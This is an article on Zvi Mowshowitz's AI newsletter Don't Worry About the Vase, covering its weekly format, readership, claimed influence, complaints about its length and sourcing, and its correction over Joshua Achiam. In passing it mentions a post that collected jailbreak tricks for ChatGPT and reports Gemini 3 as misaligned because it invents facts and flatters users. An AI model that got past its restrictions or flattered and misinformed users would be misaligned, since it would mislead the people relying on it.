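# Influence and reception of Don't Worry About the Vase in the AI safety community

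## What the blog is and how it is made

Don't Worry About the Vase is a free blog by the American writer Zvi Mowshowitz, mostly about artificial intelligence. Its main feature is a long weekly post, numbered "AI #1", "AI #2" and so on, in which Mowshowitz collects the week's AI news, quotes other people's comments on it and adds his own judgement. He also writes separate posts on new AI models, documents from the companies that build them and proposed laws, and less often on housing, education, medicine, games and other subjects. He usually publishes five posts a week, including the weekly AI post.

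Mowshowitz studied mathematics at Columbia University and first became known as a professional player of Magic: The Gathering, a strategy card game. He won a Pro Tour event in Tokyo in 2001 and entered the game's Hall of Fame in 2007. Later he worked at the trading firm Jane Street Capital and in the gambling industry, and ran MetaMed, a medical research company that closed in 2015. He founded Balsa Research, a think tank that has campaigned to change US law on shipping, housing and environmental review, and he sits on the board of the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques. None of these jobs was in AI research, but most involved making quick judgements on incomplete information, as writing the blog does.

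### The community he writes from

That board seat places Mowshowitz well inside the rationalist community, a network of readers and writers who study how to reason better and who were arguing about the dangers of AI long before chatbots existed. They meet mainly on LessWrong, a public forum where members post essays and readers vote and comment on them. Mowshowitz's posts appear there in full. The rationalists overlap heavily with the AI safety community of researchers, policy workers, funders and writers who try to reduce the risk of severe harm from advanced AI.

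Much of both groups' discussion is about existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. In *The Problem*, an introduction from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute posted on LessWrong, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) make a stark version of the argument. They argue that AI progress has no natural stopping point at human ability, that systems far more capable than people will very likely pursue goals, and that today's methods will very likely give them the wrong goals, which would make them lethal to build. Many people in the field agree that the danger is real but don't accept that conclusion, and their estimates of the risk vary widely. Bensinger and colleagues quote Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in AI, giving a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years, and also putting the threat above 50%.

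Mowshowitz, who writes the blog's news coverage, is firmly among those worried about AI risk. In *Being Against Handoverism* (2026) he argues that, apart from not building superintelligent AI, every plan he knows of either hands control to the machines or is at least as bad.

### From essays to Covid to AI

The blog started on WordPress in the 2010s with essays on reasoning and institutions. A typical essay from this period is "Slack" (2017), about the value of keeping some spare capacity in one's life. In 2020 Mowshowitz began a weekly Covid post, which already had much of the format of his later AI posts: the week's numbers and news, long quotations, and continuing disagreement with the authorities.

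In a February 2021 essay on expertise, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander used Mowshowitz as an example of an outsider worth trusting on Covid. Alexander, a psychiatrist and probably the best-known rationalist blogger, reasoned that a blogger can focus solely on being right, while the head of a public health agency must also hold on to power. This is one friendly writer's view of the Covid coverage and doesn't assess the AI coverage, but it is some evidence that Mowshowitz had a reputation for digesting a fast-moving technical subject two years before he made AI his main one.

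"AI #1: Sydney and Bing" came out in February 2023, just after Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, alarmed its testers. The Covid series wound down around the same time. Mowshowitz published AI #197 on 3 December 2026, a little over 197 weeks after the first, so he has missed about one week in almost four years.

### Inside a weekly update

Mowshowitz's *AI #197* (2026), a good example, begins with about a dozen paragraphs on the week, before any table of contents. He says he is back from holiday, on a seven-day schedule and still behind. He reports that US agencies and a group of eight large technology companies have issued separate joint statements on cryptography, and that the companies are urging a rapid move to codes that quantum computers cannot break. He tells readers to upgrade and promises full coverage once the situation is clearer. He then links to the separate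 posts he has written since the last update, including a verdict on OpenAI's newest model, an account of how OpenAI measures its base models, a monthly roundup of non-AI topics, and advice on charitable giving with news from Balsa Research.

In some of these opening paragraphs, Mowshowitz gives his judgement before the evidence. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had published a paper calling for developers to "neutralise" AI systems so that nobody could claim the systems deserve rights. Mowshowitz calls this an "extremely terrible and mistaken approach", briefly gives his reasons, and postpones proper coverage until the following week. He summarises the Nvidia chief executive's testimony to Congress from reports of it. He praises a report on AI in California in a single sentence and gives it its own entry further down.

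Mowshowitz uses the phrase "speed premium" three times on Don't Worry About the Vase's description page. He never defines it, but he evidently means that publishing quickly is valuable in itself and that he accepts less checking in exchange. As a result, he often corrects posts after emailing the first version to subscribers, and he advises anyone who wants the most accurate text to click through to the website.

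The table of contents follows the opening and, in this case, has at least twenty entries. Most have a running joke as a title, followed by a short gloss. The first two are "Language Models Offer Mundane Utility" and "Language Models Don't Offer Mundane Utility", where mundane utility means ordinary practical usefulness. The next sections cover tests of models ("On Your Marks"), the choice between rival models, and AI agents, which that week were used for Black Friday shopping. Later sections cover harms (fakes and bots, copyright, hacking, lost jobs), then product launches, other company news and money. The post then argues about where AI is heading, in sections such as "Quiet Speculations" and "The Plan Is No Plan".

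Policy and alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) usually come late in Mowshowitz's weekly posts. When a week has too much material for one post, he splits it in two by subject. *AI #176 Part 2*, from the summer of 2026, covers speculation, rhetoric, policy and alignment research, while the first part covers practical matters. Someone who starts at the top and stops halfway will therefore have read a lot about products and jobs but little about existential risk.

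He has two remedies for this. He bolds the entries he considers unusually important. In *AI #197* the first eighteen entries are in plain type, and the first bold one is the nineteenth, "Quickly, There's No Time", on the race between AI developers. He also keeps recurring headings in a consistent order, so a regular reader soon learns what to skip. Six headings, from "Language Models Offer Mundane Utility" to "The Hackening", appear in the same order in *AI #193* of 5 November 2026, *AI #194* of 12 November and *AI #197*, though the other entries between them change. Mowshowitz plainly expects people to skip, since he tells them to read whichever parts they find valuable. In *AI #194* he mentioned that he was about to give a talk in Washington on keeping up with AI on a limited time budget.

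Each section consists of quotations, each followed by a comment. In September 2026, for example, Mowshowitz quoted an estimate by the economist Robin Hanson that 12% of voters in the 2028 US presidential election will consult a language model and that 78% of those will do what it recommends. Mowshowitz called the figures reasonable if "consult" means being truly unsure how to vote. He reasoned that most American voters already know their party, so perhaps 3% of the electorate is open to persuasion this way, which is still a lot when margins are thin. He expected the direct effect to be small, because a company that adjusted its model to exploit this would probably get caught.

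Other comments are rebuttals. The same week, Mowshowitz quoted Joshua Saxe, who works on AI and computer security, suggesting that coding agents have made programmers perhaps three times as productive and may do the same for criminals breaking into networks. Mowshowitz objected that this estimate assumes the multiplier will stay where it is today. He argued that once an attacker has a working procedure, a better model can try it on every target for the price of the computing, so the gain might be tenfold or a thousandfold, while each defender still has to secure their own systems. Readers get Saxe's view and Mowshowitz's response almost together, which explains much of the blog's appeal and much of the trouble it causes.

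That September update quotes at least sixteen people and organisations by name from its opening through its sections on jobs, including a New York Times reporter, a magazine essayist, two AI companies and several people posting on social media. LessWrong labels its copy of *AI #195* (19 November 2026) a 61-minute read, or about 15,000 words at 250 words a minute.

### The posts around it

The weekly update is long even though Mowshowitz regularly moves material out of it. In *AI #151*, in January 2026, he announced that there was so much news about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, that it would get its own updates. That series had reached its seventh instalment by mid-April. In August he described a new direction, with more posts on single AI topics and more polish on each.

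Model releases get the most methodical treatment. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* that early feedback was unpromising but that it was very early days. He already had a post queued on the system card, the document in which a developer reports its safety tests and other findings about a model. He waited to judge the model's abilities until people had used it for a while. Two weeks later he wrote that Astra had the intelligence but had gone backwards in many forms of usefulness, and that he was still mostly using a Claude model from Anthropic. The speed premium therefore has limits, since he comments at once on a company's documents but waits to hear from other users before rating its models.

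The posts from 9 to 24 April 2026 illustrate the blog's mix of topics. Mowshowitz published one every weekday, twelve in all. Half were about two Anthropic models, with three posts on Claude Mythos and three on Claude Opus 4.7. Each set began with the document Anthropic had published about the model. Two more posts were weekly updates, one of them a day late because he used that Thursday to cover a podcast interview with Nvidia's chief executive and the arguments over it. The other four dealt with that interview, programming agents, political violence and the month's non-AI news.

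Mowshowitz reads other kinds of company documents just as closely. In autumn 2026 he wrote separate posts about the filing for Anthropic's share offering and a revision of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. He warned in *AI #193* that the Model Spec post was "for diehards only". Such posts can become outdated quickly. Google announced a stronger model two weeks after the one whose safety documents he had just reviewed, and he conceded in *AI #192* (2026) that the announcement largely invalidated his post.

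Mowshowitz also covers law and policy. In 2024 he wrote several posts on SB 1047, a California bill, vetoed by the governor, that would have put safety duties on developers of the largest models. In June 2026 he went through a policy blueprint from OpenAI under headings such as "A National Framework" and found it much better than he had expected. Whether a bill gets its own post depends partly on what else is happening. When Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced an outright ban on superintelligence in September 2026, he covered it in his weekly update because the week was so crowded, and remarked that in a normal week such items would have had their own coverage.

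### Where it appears and who pays

The blog's primary home is Substack, a newsletter service. Mowshowitz also publishes the same posts on his old WordPress site, and readers can comment on either. A copy on the forum LessWrong can appear the same day, as it did with *AI #195*. The podcast *LessWrong posts by zvi* carries narrations of the LessWrong copies, and a separate podcast feed has used synthetic voices.

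Don't Worry About the Vase is free to read, and paid subscribers get nothing extra. Mowshowitz asks readers not to pay unless they want to give him money and can afford to. He says the payments help him justify the hours he spends on the blog and might let him hire help. He also consults for $1,000 an hour, with a lower rate for non-commercial projects he considers clearly good for the world, and clients can use those hours to commission a post. He can generally write a post in three hours if he already knows what he wants to say.

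Mowshowitz now considers himself a journalist, though his rules are gentler on sources than most journalists' are. Sources can declare a remark off the record after making it, which ordinary reporters do not allow. If he thinks someone should have asked for confidentiality, he brings it up himself. He will try to stop writing about people who ask him to, unless they are too involved in events. He promises less fact-checking than a newspaper would, and he shortens and cleans up quotations, usually without marking the changes.

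He mostly reads what is public, selects from it and argues with it, and does little original reporting. In *AI #196* (2026), where he thanked readers for their trust, his own word for this was "curate". The show notes to *Pick Your Poison* (2026), his eleventh appearance on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, call him "the closest thing the field has to a running chronicle". That phrase accurately describes his weekly output, though the show has reason to praise a frequent guest.

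## Who reads it, and what influence can be traced

In April 2026, the writer of another AI newsletter posted a guide on LessWrong to 38 people and publications worth following, and put Mowshowitz first. The writer reads most of the blog's competitors and spends several hours a day keeping up with AI, but would "unquestionably" choose Mowshowitz if limited to one person, for his comprehensive coverage and solid judgement. The writer's one complaint was that Mowshowitz publishes so much, and although the writer reads all of it, the guide advises everyone else to skim.

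This is one person's view, though they had 37 alternatives to compare him with. It also reflects their interest in AI safety and strategy, the abilities of new models, and where the technology is heading, which are also the blog's main subjects. Someone who wanted to follow AI in schools or hospitals might rank the 38 quite differently.

Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, give similar but more mixed accounts. In a thread on how to follow AI safety news, active by March 2025, one participant listed Mowshowitz's newsletter and the Center for AI Safety's as weekly sources. The participant considered such sources "fairly essential reading" but admitted to not reading them reliably, because newsletters pile up in a folder that is overwhelming to open. Another participant wrote that whenever Mowshowitz posts, he has covered nearly everything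 important the participant had seen by then. This is a rough check of his coverage, made from memory, but a relevant one. The same reader still lacked a way to learn which AI coding tools were good, a subject on which Mowshowitz has since written a series.

Resource lists are weaker evidence than they look because their compilers borrow from each other. *Top AI safety newsletters, books, podcasts, etc* (Robertson and Elverlin, 2025) announced a page of recommended sources on AISafety.com, a directory for people new to the field. A commenter suggested more and linked to the Effective Altruism Forum thread, and Robertson replied that he had added some from both the comment and the thread. A few enthusiasts in one thread can therefore put a newsletter on several lists. Another list on the same forum includes Don't Worry About the Vase, but its compiler copied the blog's own description.

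Staff at 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, have praised him in stronger terms. In the introduction to their 2024 podcast interview, *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, they called him a "superhuman information-absorbing-and-processing machine" and said he had spent as much time as anyone in the world tracking AI over the previous two years. The praise is more convincing because he attacks the organisation's career advice in the same interview.

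Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, called the blog "influential" in *The AI Safety Debates with Zvi Mowshowitz*, an episode recorded in 2023. Two years later, introducing *Zvi Mowshowitz on Longer Timelines, RL-induced Doom*, he called the blog "essential" and Mowshowitz "my friend". It was Mowshowitz's tenth appearance, a record for the show. Labenz told listeners that he disagreed with Mowshowitz, or was at least very unsure, about the sale of Nvidia chips to China, but had not challenged him because the conversation was already so long.

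Nearly all these people work on AI risk or write about it for others who do. Their testimony is good evidence that the blog matters inside that community, but little evidence that it matters to anyone outside it. Jason Collins is a small exception. His blog is not devoted to AI safety, and he recommends Don't Worry About the Vase to his Substack subscribers. But he also recommends Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten, so even his readers are not far from the rationalists.

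### How many people read it

The subscriber figure in circulation, 33,000, appears without a source in Yespress' *Zvi Mowshowitz*, an admiring online profile from 2026. The profile gets two checkable dates wrong. It puts the blog's Substack launch in 2020 and the founding of Balsa Research at about 2015, but in *Looking Back on Posts From 2022*, Mowshowitz called 2022 his first year on Substack and named an article from that year as one of his bigger reasons for going ahead with Balsa. The true subscriber figure could easily be of that order, but nobody can check it, and the profile is too unreliable to treat 33,000 as a fact.

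Other measures are firmer but less informative. The June 2026 entry *Don't Worry About the Vase* in Reletter, a commercial newsletter directory, lists the blog at 99th and 95th in two of Substack's charts. Chart positions show how a newsletter ranks against others, not how many people read it. About a week after publication, *AI #193* had 122 likes and 53 comments. Most email subscribers never like or comment on the website, so these figures count only the most engaged readers.

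Mowshowitz's review of 2022 gives a better idea of how people found and used the blog, though it dates from just before the weekly AI series. He said the blog's reach was growing slowly. His most-read post that year argued that laws requiring car seats discourage people from having a third child. The second most-read was "Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day", which collected users' tricks for getting round the chatbot's restrictions. He wrote it because the tricks were scattered and short-lived, and he bet that nobody else would put them in one place. Only one Covid post drew much more traffic than usual, because of a link from elsewhere.

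In the same review he guessed that perhaps a quarter of readers click on even one link in a very long post, though habits may have changed since. If that is roughly right, most of his readers know the week's papers and company documents only through the passages he quotes and his comments on them, so his choice of what to quote matters a good deal, however many subscribers he has.

### Readers in the laboratories

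In the 2023 interview, Labenz asked Mowshowitz whether he wrote with the heads of the AI companies in mind. He said he writes partly for himself, the way he would have wanted to read it if he had not done the work, and partly for a few people with real influence over events. He said the one person in the world he would choose to persuade was Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, ahead of Joe Biden, then US president. He hoped that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were reading him.

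Mowshowitz did not expect to reach most people directly. He described three levels of people: those who produce new ideas, those who can absorb them in raw form, and those who need someone on the second level to digest them first. A weekly post of 10,000 dense words is for the second level, who can pass on a shorter version. He conceded that on most subjects he would not read such a post himself, even a very good one. He was wary of trying to frighten the general public because he thought they might then demand rules that made current AI less useful without affecting the dangerous research.

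He also wanted to persuade particular opponents. He said that a handful of respected people supplied most of the arguments against worrying, and that it would matter if even one of them changed their mind. He thought Yann LeCun, then Meta's best-known AI scientist, could overturn the debate alone by changing sides. He had given up on the investor Marc Andreessen, who he thought was not interested in listening to arguments.

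This plan makes his influence hard to measure. An engineer might read the blog and repeat an argument to a manager, who uses it in a meeting. The manager may never learn where the argument came from, and no document will mention Mowshowitz. The absence of citations is therefore only weak evidence that he lacks influence, but it doesn't show that he has any. Writers also have a motive to believe a theory under which their success leaves no trace.

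By 2023, Mowshowitz had talked with engineers at three companies, apparently OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and he said that he had at least one reader at each. He named nobody. The claim is easy to believe, because three readers among thousands of employees would make it true, but it establishes only that some employees read him. The laboratories and his reputation have both grown a great deal since then.

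A public reply is better evidence because anyone can see it. In 2022 Mowshowitz wrote that he disliked the tactical play of an AI built for Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayal. The man who had built the AI replied in the comments that its tactics were world class, and disputed the example in the post. They argued in detail and appealed to expert opinion, and Mowshowitz played a game against some bots. He did not retract his criticism, but he added the builder's side to the post and later concluded that he had held the AI to too high a standard. The exchange shows that a leading developer read the blog closely enough to contest a point about a board game, though the text that changed as a result was Mowshowitz's.

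Other apparent replies are weaker evidence. In November 2026 critics accused Anthropic of planning to hand power over to AI systems, and Amodei answered at length on Twitter. Mowshowitz took part in that argument and reported Amodei's reply in *AI #196*. But he described Amodei as responding to the latest accusations, which many people had made, and his own position was that Anthropic had no real plan. The exchange shows that both men took part in the same debate, but not that Amodei was answering Mowshowitz or had read him.

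None of this shows that a laboratory changed a decision because of the blog. Showing that would require an employee to say so, or a company to revise a document soon after he criticised it and cite his criticism as the reason. Timing alone would not be enough, because his reviews of safety documents often repeat objections that others are making the same week.

### Policy and money

The evidence that the blog has influenced government is weaker. Mowshowitz's posts on California's SB 1047 establish only what he thought about the bill. Crediting him with any effect on its text would require a legislator or an aide who recalled using the posts, or an amendment that somebody had traced to one of his suggestions. The public evidence does not meet this standard for SB 1047, for New York's RAISE Act, which sets rules for the largest AI developers, or for the federal bills of 2026. The talk he was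 due to give in Washington in November 2026 suggests that he has an audience there, but it does not show that he influenced a vote or the text of a bill.

In 2023, Mowshowitz was unsure how such influence works. He contrasted his view with that of the economist Tyler Cowen, who thought critics of AI should publish academic papers, persuade other academics, and through them reach officials and eventually lawmakers. Mowshowitz thought this might work but could see no experiment that would settle it. He was not even sure how much convincing the president would achieve.

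Mowshowitz has the clearest power over decisions in grantmaking. He and Labenz have both worked as recommenders for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, advising on who should receive its grants, some of which go to AI safety projects. In a 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, they compared their experiences at length and concluded that the field had many more good projects than money to pay for them. Mowshowitz planned to publish a guide for other donors. In *AI #196*, published at Thanksgiving 2026, he wrote that he had "become trusted to distribute remarkably large amounts of money" to causes he believes in. He didn't give a sum or name a funder in that passage.

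This influence is Mowshowitz's more than the blog's. A fund could value his judgement because of his writing, his years as a trader or his friendships in the community, and nobody has established how much each matters. Still, a grant recommendation is a specific act with a specific recipient, and nobody can point to anything as specific linking him to a law or a laboratory's policy. Recommending grants also means that he helps decide who gets money in a field he writes about. Labenz, one of his warmest public supporters, has done the same job.

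In 2022, several readers also paid for Mowshowitz's first commissioned post, a response to "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities". That essay, on why advanced AI would probably kill everyone, was written by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the researcher who did most to start the argument about AI risk. Mowshowitz had doubted that his thoughts on it were worth having, but people in the community evidently wanted him to judge its central argument even before he began writing weekly AI updates.

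### Why insiders might talk to him

In the same Thanksgiving message, Mowshowitz wrote that many people were listening to his advice "in both public and private". The private part is impossible to check, partly because of his own confidentiality rules. On Don't Worry About the Vase, he promises to honour any request to keep a conversation off the record, leave a source unnamed, or use what he hears only as background. He also tries to act the same whether or not he knows a secret, so that nobody can work it out from the subjects he avoids.

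This offer is attractive to employees of AI companies, who could lose their jobs over a careless remark. Mowshowitz also accepts such requests afterwards from sources who have said too much, but he will not remove what he has already published. He takes private messages on Twitter and LessWrong, and people who have his number can use the encrypted service Signal.

Mowshowitz says he tries not to make sources regret talking to him, except those who knew they were fair game and talked anyway. He also says he has signed confidentiality agreements over the years but is under none whose existence he would have to hide, so readers can ask him whether he has signed one with a company he covers.

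The rules explain why insiders might talk to him, but not how many do. They also make his influence harder to establish. If a senior researcher told him that a post had changed a lab's plans, he might well be unable to say so. Readers have to either take his word for the private conversations or leave them out. Leaving them out is safer, since a writer is badly placed to judge how seriously people took his advice.

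### The press

Mowshowitz reached a general audience under his own name on 13 December 2023, when Vox published his article "We're still in a fight for survival when it comes to AI safety". The article is listed in the references of *Zvi Mowshowitz*, a copy of his Wikipedia article. On the same day, he welcomed new subscribers and did some housekeeping in *The Best of Don't Worry About the Vase* (Mowshowitz, 2023), so he seems to have expected the Vox article to bring visitors. The article is evidence that editors at a large news site thought his argument worth printing, but not that reporters rely on the blog for facts.

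In November 2025 Techmeme, a site that gathers the day's technology headlines, listed Mowshowitz's post on the safety documents for Google's Gemini 3 model. In *Gemini 3*, he called the model excellent but found the safety report highly frustrating because Google had withheld key information or made it hard to understand. He saw no severe safety problem with the model but thought it "seriously misaligned in many ways", meaning that it pursued the goals of its training at the expense of the current conversation and so tended to invent facts and flatter users. Technology reporters read Techmeme for leads, so a listing puts a post before them, though it doesn't mean that any of them used it.

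Mowshowitz lets people quote or reprint his posts without asking, provided that they name him and link to the original. A site that normally pays guest writers must pay him too. Reprints of whole posts should therefore be easy to trace, but an editor who only gets an idea from a post doesn't have to credit or pay him.

### A newsletter of record?

Don't Worry About the Vase has a good claim to be a source people can consult later to find out what happened, as they would a newspaper of record. Its numbered posts form a nearly unbroken weekly archive, and admirers praise their breadth most. In the 2023 interview, Mowshowitz said he wanted it to be a "one-stop shop" for someone who ignored AI for the rest of the week. He also wanted to build up readers' understanding over months, which is closer to teaching than to record-keeping. People also trust a newspaper of record to be accurate, a standard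 that is harder for him to meet because he puts speed ahead of full checking.

The strongest recommendation of Mowshowitz comes from the April 2026 guide, but even it does not advise relying on him alone. It calls the Center for AI Safety's newsletter perhaps the best single place to find all the latest safety news. It also values Transformer, which publishes a weekly newsletter and separate articles, for often having news that many of the guide writer's other sources missed. Mowshowitz was one of those other sources, so his coverage may have gaps that a regular reader notices.

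In Import AI, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark examines a few papers or topics in depth each week, without trying to be complete. It is a better and much quicker read for someone who wants to understand three new pieces of research. But Clark helps run Anthropic, a company that any record of the field has to cover. Mowshowitz doesn't work for any such company, which is a real advantage when the week's main story is about Anthropic.

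Mowshowitz and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) both covered Gemini 3, but with different emphases. In *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, CAIS reported that the model had come top in the center's own tests of text and vision. It compared the model with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released a week later, which averaged second place on both but led the safety rankings. The same issue also covered the revived effort in Washington to override state AI laws. Mowshowitz devoted a long post to the model's safety documents, showing how little Google had disclosed about its safety, and left its abilities to cover later.

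## Complaints about length, speed and reliance on Twitter

The April 2026 guide that ranked Mowshowitz first also counted 11 posts and about 97,000 words from him in the first half of that month. That averages about 8,800 words a post. At 240 words a minute, a normal adult pace, reading them all takes nearly seven hours, or 37 minutes every weekday. Someone who works on AI could manage that, but it doesn't include time to read the papers he discusses. He may have written more than usual in those two weeks because he was covering Anthropic's Claude Mythos, but the guide's advice to skim is still understandable.

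Another complaint comes from a LessWrong thread, apparently from the end of 2024, about whether the site's writers are too wordy. One commenter defended them by comparing the previous day's top ten posts with the top articles on Hacker News, a site where programmers share links. The LessWrong posts averaged 2,581 words, slightly fewer than the articles, and the commenter added "God damn it Zvi" beside the figure. Mowshowitz's post had 10,212 words, about two-fifths of the total, and the next longest had 4,807. Without his post, the average falls to about 1,730. The remark was a joke, and the comparison took five minutes and covered only one day.

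Sustained criticism of the length of Mowshowitz's posts is harder to find. The thread was mainly about Yudkowsky, and its first post accused him of losing a wider audience by taking too long to reach the point. Some replies apply equally well to Mowshowitz. One commenter argued that short statements lack context and so invite misreading, and another that concise writing takes the writer more time. The second commenter quoted an exchange in which Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, told Yudkowsky that he read far more of Yudkowsky's papers than of his blog posts. Yudkowsky answered that polished papers took too long, and guessed that a hundred times as much blog writing would have more impact. Mowshowitz, who publishes weekly, has made much the same choice.

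Some of the length comes from quoting other people. In his weekly update of early October 2024, Mowshowitz reproduced several long posts and threads in full, partly for reference. Partway through one by Yudkowsky, which compares building safe AI to flying to the moon, he told readers that many of them could skip ahead, then included the rest so that it would be easy to find later. Quoting at this length is sensible for an archive, but it makes a digest tiresome to read.

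He also had Google's NotebookLM, an AI tool that turns documents into podcasts, make an episode from that update. He judged that the six-minute episode conveyed about as much as two minutes of quick reading. It also made an important error, describing OpenAI's planned change of corporate form as already complete, which he took as a sign that he needed to word things more clearly. AI summaries have improved a lot since 2024, so a reader who tried this today would probably get a better result.

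Splitting an update in two, as Mowshowitz did again in *AI #131 Part 1* (2025), doesn't make it shorter, and moving stories into separate posts has not solved the problem either. *AI #196* was still "an unusually large weekly post" even though he had already given separate posts to the return of Nvidia's chief executive, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a long podcast interview and OpenAI's newest model card.

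He answers these complaints by saying that nobody has to read everything and that the bold entries in the table of contents help readers choose. In *AI #196*, six of the first 31 entries are bold, which narrows the choice considerably. This works less well in *AI #194*, where the first fifteen entries have neither bold type nor the usual one-line gloss. Newcomers have to guess what an entry like "Get My Agent on the Line" covers, though regular readers will know.

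The answer is adequate for people who want a few interesting items a week. Readers who need to be sure they have missed nothing important must still either read the whole post or trust Mowshowitz's choice of what to put in bold.

### Twitter as a source

Mowshowitz relies heavily on Twitter (renamed X in 2023). In the openings of *AI #197* and *AI #196*, five of the 16 links to pages other than his own go to X. This is only a rough guide to what he quotes, because the openings cover the week's biggest stories, which tend to come with an official statement or a recording. The later sections contain many more remarks by individuals, so posts on X probably make up a larger share there.

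These links serve different purposes. One in *AI #197* leads to a comment by the chief executive of Cloudflare, an internet security company, on how serious the week's cryptography news was. Another, in *AI #196*, leads to Amodei's long reply to his critics, a post that was itself the news.

Elsewhere he links to other people's posts about a source instead of the source itself. In *AI #196* he reported that Anthropic had cut its proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines of computer-checkable code to 76,000, and linked to a third party's post. In *AI #195* his link for Neon, a new Google model, also goes to an individual user's post. When he harshly criticised the CAIS paper on "neutralising" AI systems, he linked to another user's post and to CAIS's own announcement on X, but not directly to the paper, so readers who want to check his verdict have to start from social media.

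There is still a good case for using Twitter. *Information streams* (2026), a guide by someone who experiments with AI professionally, calls it the best place to follow the subject "by a country mile", because the best people in the field are so active there. The April 2026 guide on LessWrong supports this to some extent, listing 7 of its 38 sources by their Twitter accounts, including an OpenAI researcher and the creator of Claude Code. A writer who ignored Twitter would see such people's remarks late or not at all.

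*Information streams* adds that this works only for someone who follows the right people. An official who is not free to post, or a researcher who argues only in conference papers, will get less space in a digest built this way than a lively account that comments on everything. Readers will find this hard to notice, because quotations from sixteen people look like a broad sample even if all sixteen belong to the same circle.

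Twitter posts also lose their context easily. The October 2024 update included a Twitter conversation about chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. One participant had posted a chart from a research paper showing how much this reasoning helps models of different sizes on a fixed set of tasks. A LessWrong commenter objected that the chart measured the wrong thing, because a stronger model may no longer need written reasoning for the old tasks but still needs it for the hardest problems it can solve. Those problems are the ones that matter to people who hope to monitor powerful models by reading their reasoning. The researchers had good reason to plot what they did, but the chart reached Mowshowitz's readers as support for a conclusion it didn't justify.

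### What he undertakes to check

On the description page of Don't Worry About the Vase, Mowshowitz attributes the limits of his fact-checking to the premium on speed, the cost of verification and his wish to keep the blog free. He tries to indicate how much he trusts each item's source, and if something seems doubtful enough, he makes that very clear or leaves it out. He expects to make some errors of fact and logic, and is "not sure if I currently commit too many or too few". He evidently thinks a writer who made no errors would be publishing too slowly.

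Under his rules for quotations, he marks a cut made for space with an ellipsis and sometimes uses square brackets for a paraphrase. But he also moves paragraph breaks, turns text into numbered lists and edits for length without marking these changes. It is unclear how the unmarked editing for length fits with his promise to use an ellipsis, so a quotation without one may still be incomplete. He recommends checking the original where it matters, but few people will do that for a post with dozens of quotations.

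Anyone unhappy with how Zvi Mowshowitz has represented them can write to him, and he promises to do his best to fix the online version. If the matter is important to them, he can also put a correction in a later post for people who read by email. Otherwise, subscribers who read only the email may never learn that the original was wrong.

### The Joshua Achiam correction

The best-documented failure of this system began in the same October 2024 update, in a long account of departures and corporate changes at OpenAI. Mowshowitz wrote that Joshua Achiam, who had just become the company's head of mission alignment, had said some useful things on Twitter but also some "deeply troubling" ones, and quoted a post from 11 November 2022.

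In that post Achiam advised effective altruists to become better at judging which unlikely disasters were real. He complained about how much was written on speculative disasters from AGI (AI with the full range of human abilities), to which he thought anxious people were attaching made-up numbers. He put the chance of doom by 2032 from misaligned AGI (AGI that pursues goals its makers never intended) at less than a millionth of one percent. He gave about a 3% chance to a large accident or act of misuse involving AI, on a scale smaller than Covid.

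Mowshowitz concluded that Achiam was on record telling effective altruists that the risk from misaligned AGI was not real. He wrote that if Achiam still held such views, it was perhaps the worst possible sign, because OpenAI would in effect be making no attempt to stop AI from killing everyone. He then asked what people intended to do about it.

Mowshowitz had mistaken Achiam for the head of alignment research. Achiam's job was mission alignment, which involves working across the company to keep its work and culture in line with its mission. More seriously, Mowshowitz had misread the post. He had not searched for Achiam's other statements, and had tried to contact him in a way that did not reach him, though better ways were available.

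The error spread quickly, and Mowshowitz later acknowledged that others had quoted it elsewhere. In one example, a commenter on the LessWrong copy took the title at face value, compared Achiam with a previous head of alignment, and predicted that he would either resign within about a year or just repeat the company's line. After learning what the job was, the commenter added a note at the top telling people to disregard the comment.

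A week later Mowshowitz published *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis* (2024), which opens with an apology for both mistakes. It is several thousand words long and covers Achiam's public posts from 2021 onwards. Achiam looked at a draft to confirm it had no major errors.

Achiam's other statements contradict the first reading. In March 2021 he counted himself among the people concerned about existential risk. In April 2023 he called the risk real, even if unlikely, and in March 2024 he called unconcerned optimism indefensible. The most awkward statement for Mowshowitz, which a short search would have found, dates from 12 November 2022, one day after the post he had quoted. In it, Achiam wrote that he was not claiming that existential risk was unreal or that AGI could not lead to it.

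Mowshowitz and Achiam still disagreed after the follow-up. Achiam had also written that anyone who gave a 5–10% or greater chance of AGI immediately and intentionally killing everyone was not thinking clearly. Mowshowitz called this dismissive and overconfident. He also disagreed with Achiam's view that the ordinary safety practices of other engineering fields would be enough for AI. But he was now disputing views Achiam actually held, and he ended by saying their exchanges since the error had left him optimistic about further discussion.

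One LessWrong commenter thought Mowshowitz had no need to apologise. After reading all the additional quotations, the commenter considered the initial interpretation "entirely correct" and found Achiam's position much as expected. The commenter was right that Achiam's attitude was scornful, both of the people Mowshowitz agrees with and of their numbers, but wrong about the sentence Mowshowitz wrote, which presented Achiam as denying that the risk was real.

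Another commenter asked Achiam how likely a violent AI takeover would be if AGI did arrive by 2032. This was a better response, because the original figure, a tiny chance of doom by 2032, could mean that AGI is safe or only that it is unlikely to arrive so soon.

Mowshowitz handled the apology well. He put it first, explained what he had failed to do, and gave Achiam a chance to catch errors before publication. He corrected the original post less thoroughly. The LessWrong copy now has the right job title, and in a bracketed note Mowshowitz admits that he botched the attempt to contact Achiam and promises a response from him the following week. But the claim that Achiam is on record denying the risk remains directly below the note, so someone who finds the old post through a search could easily believe it without learning that Mowshowitz withdrew it.

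### Other errors, and who hears about them

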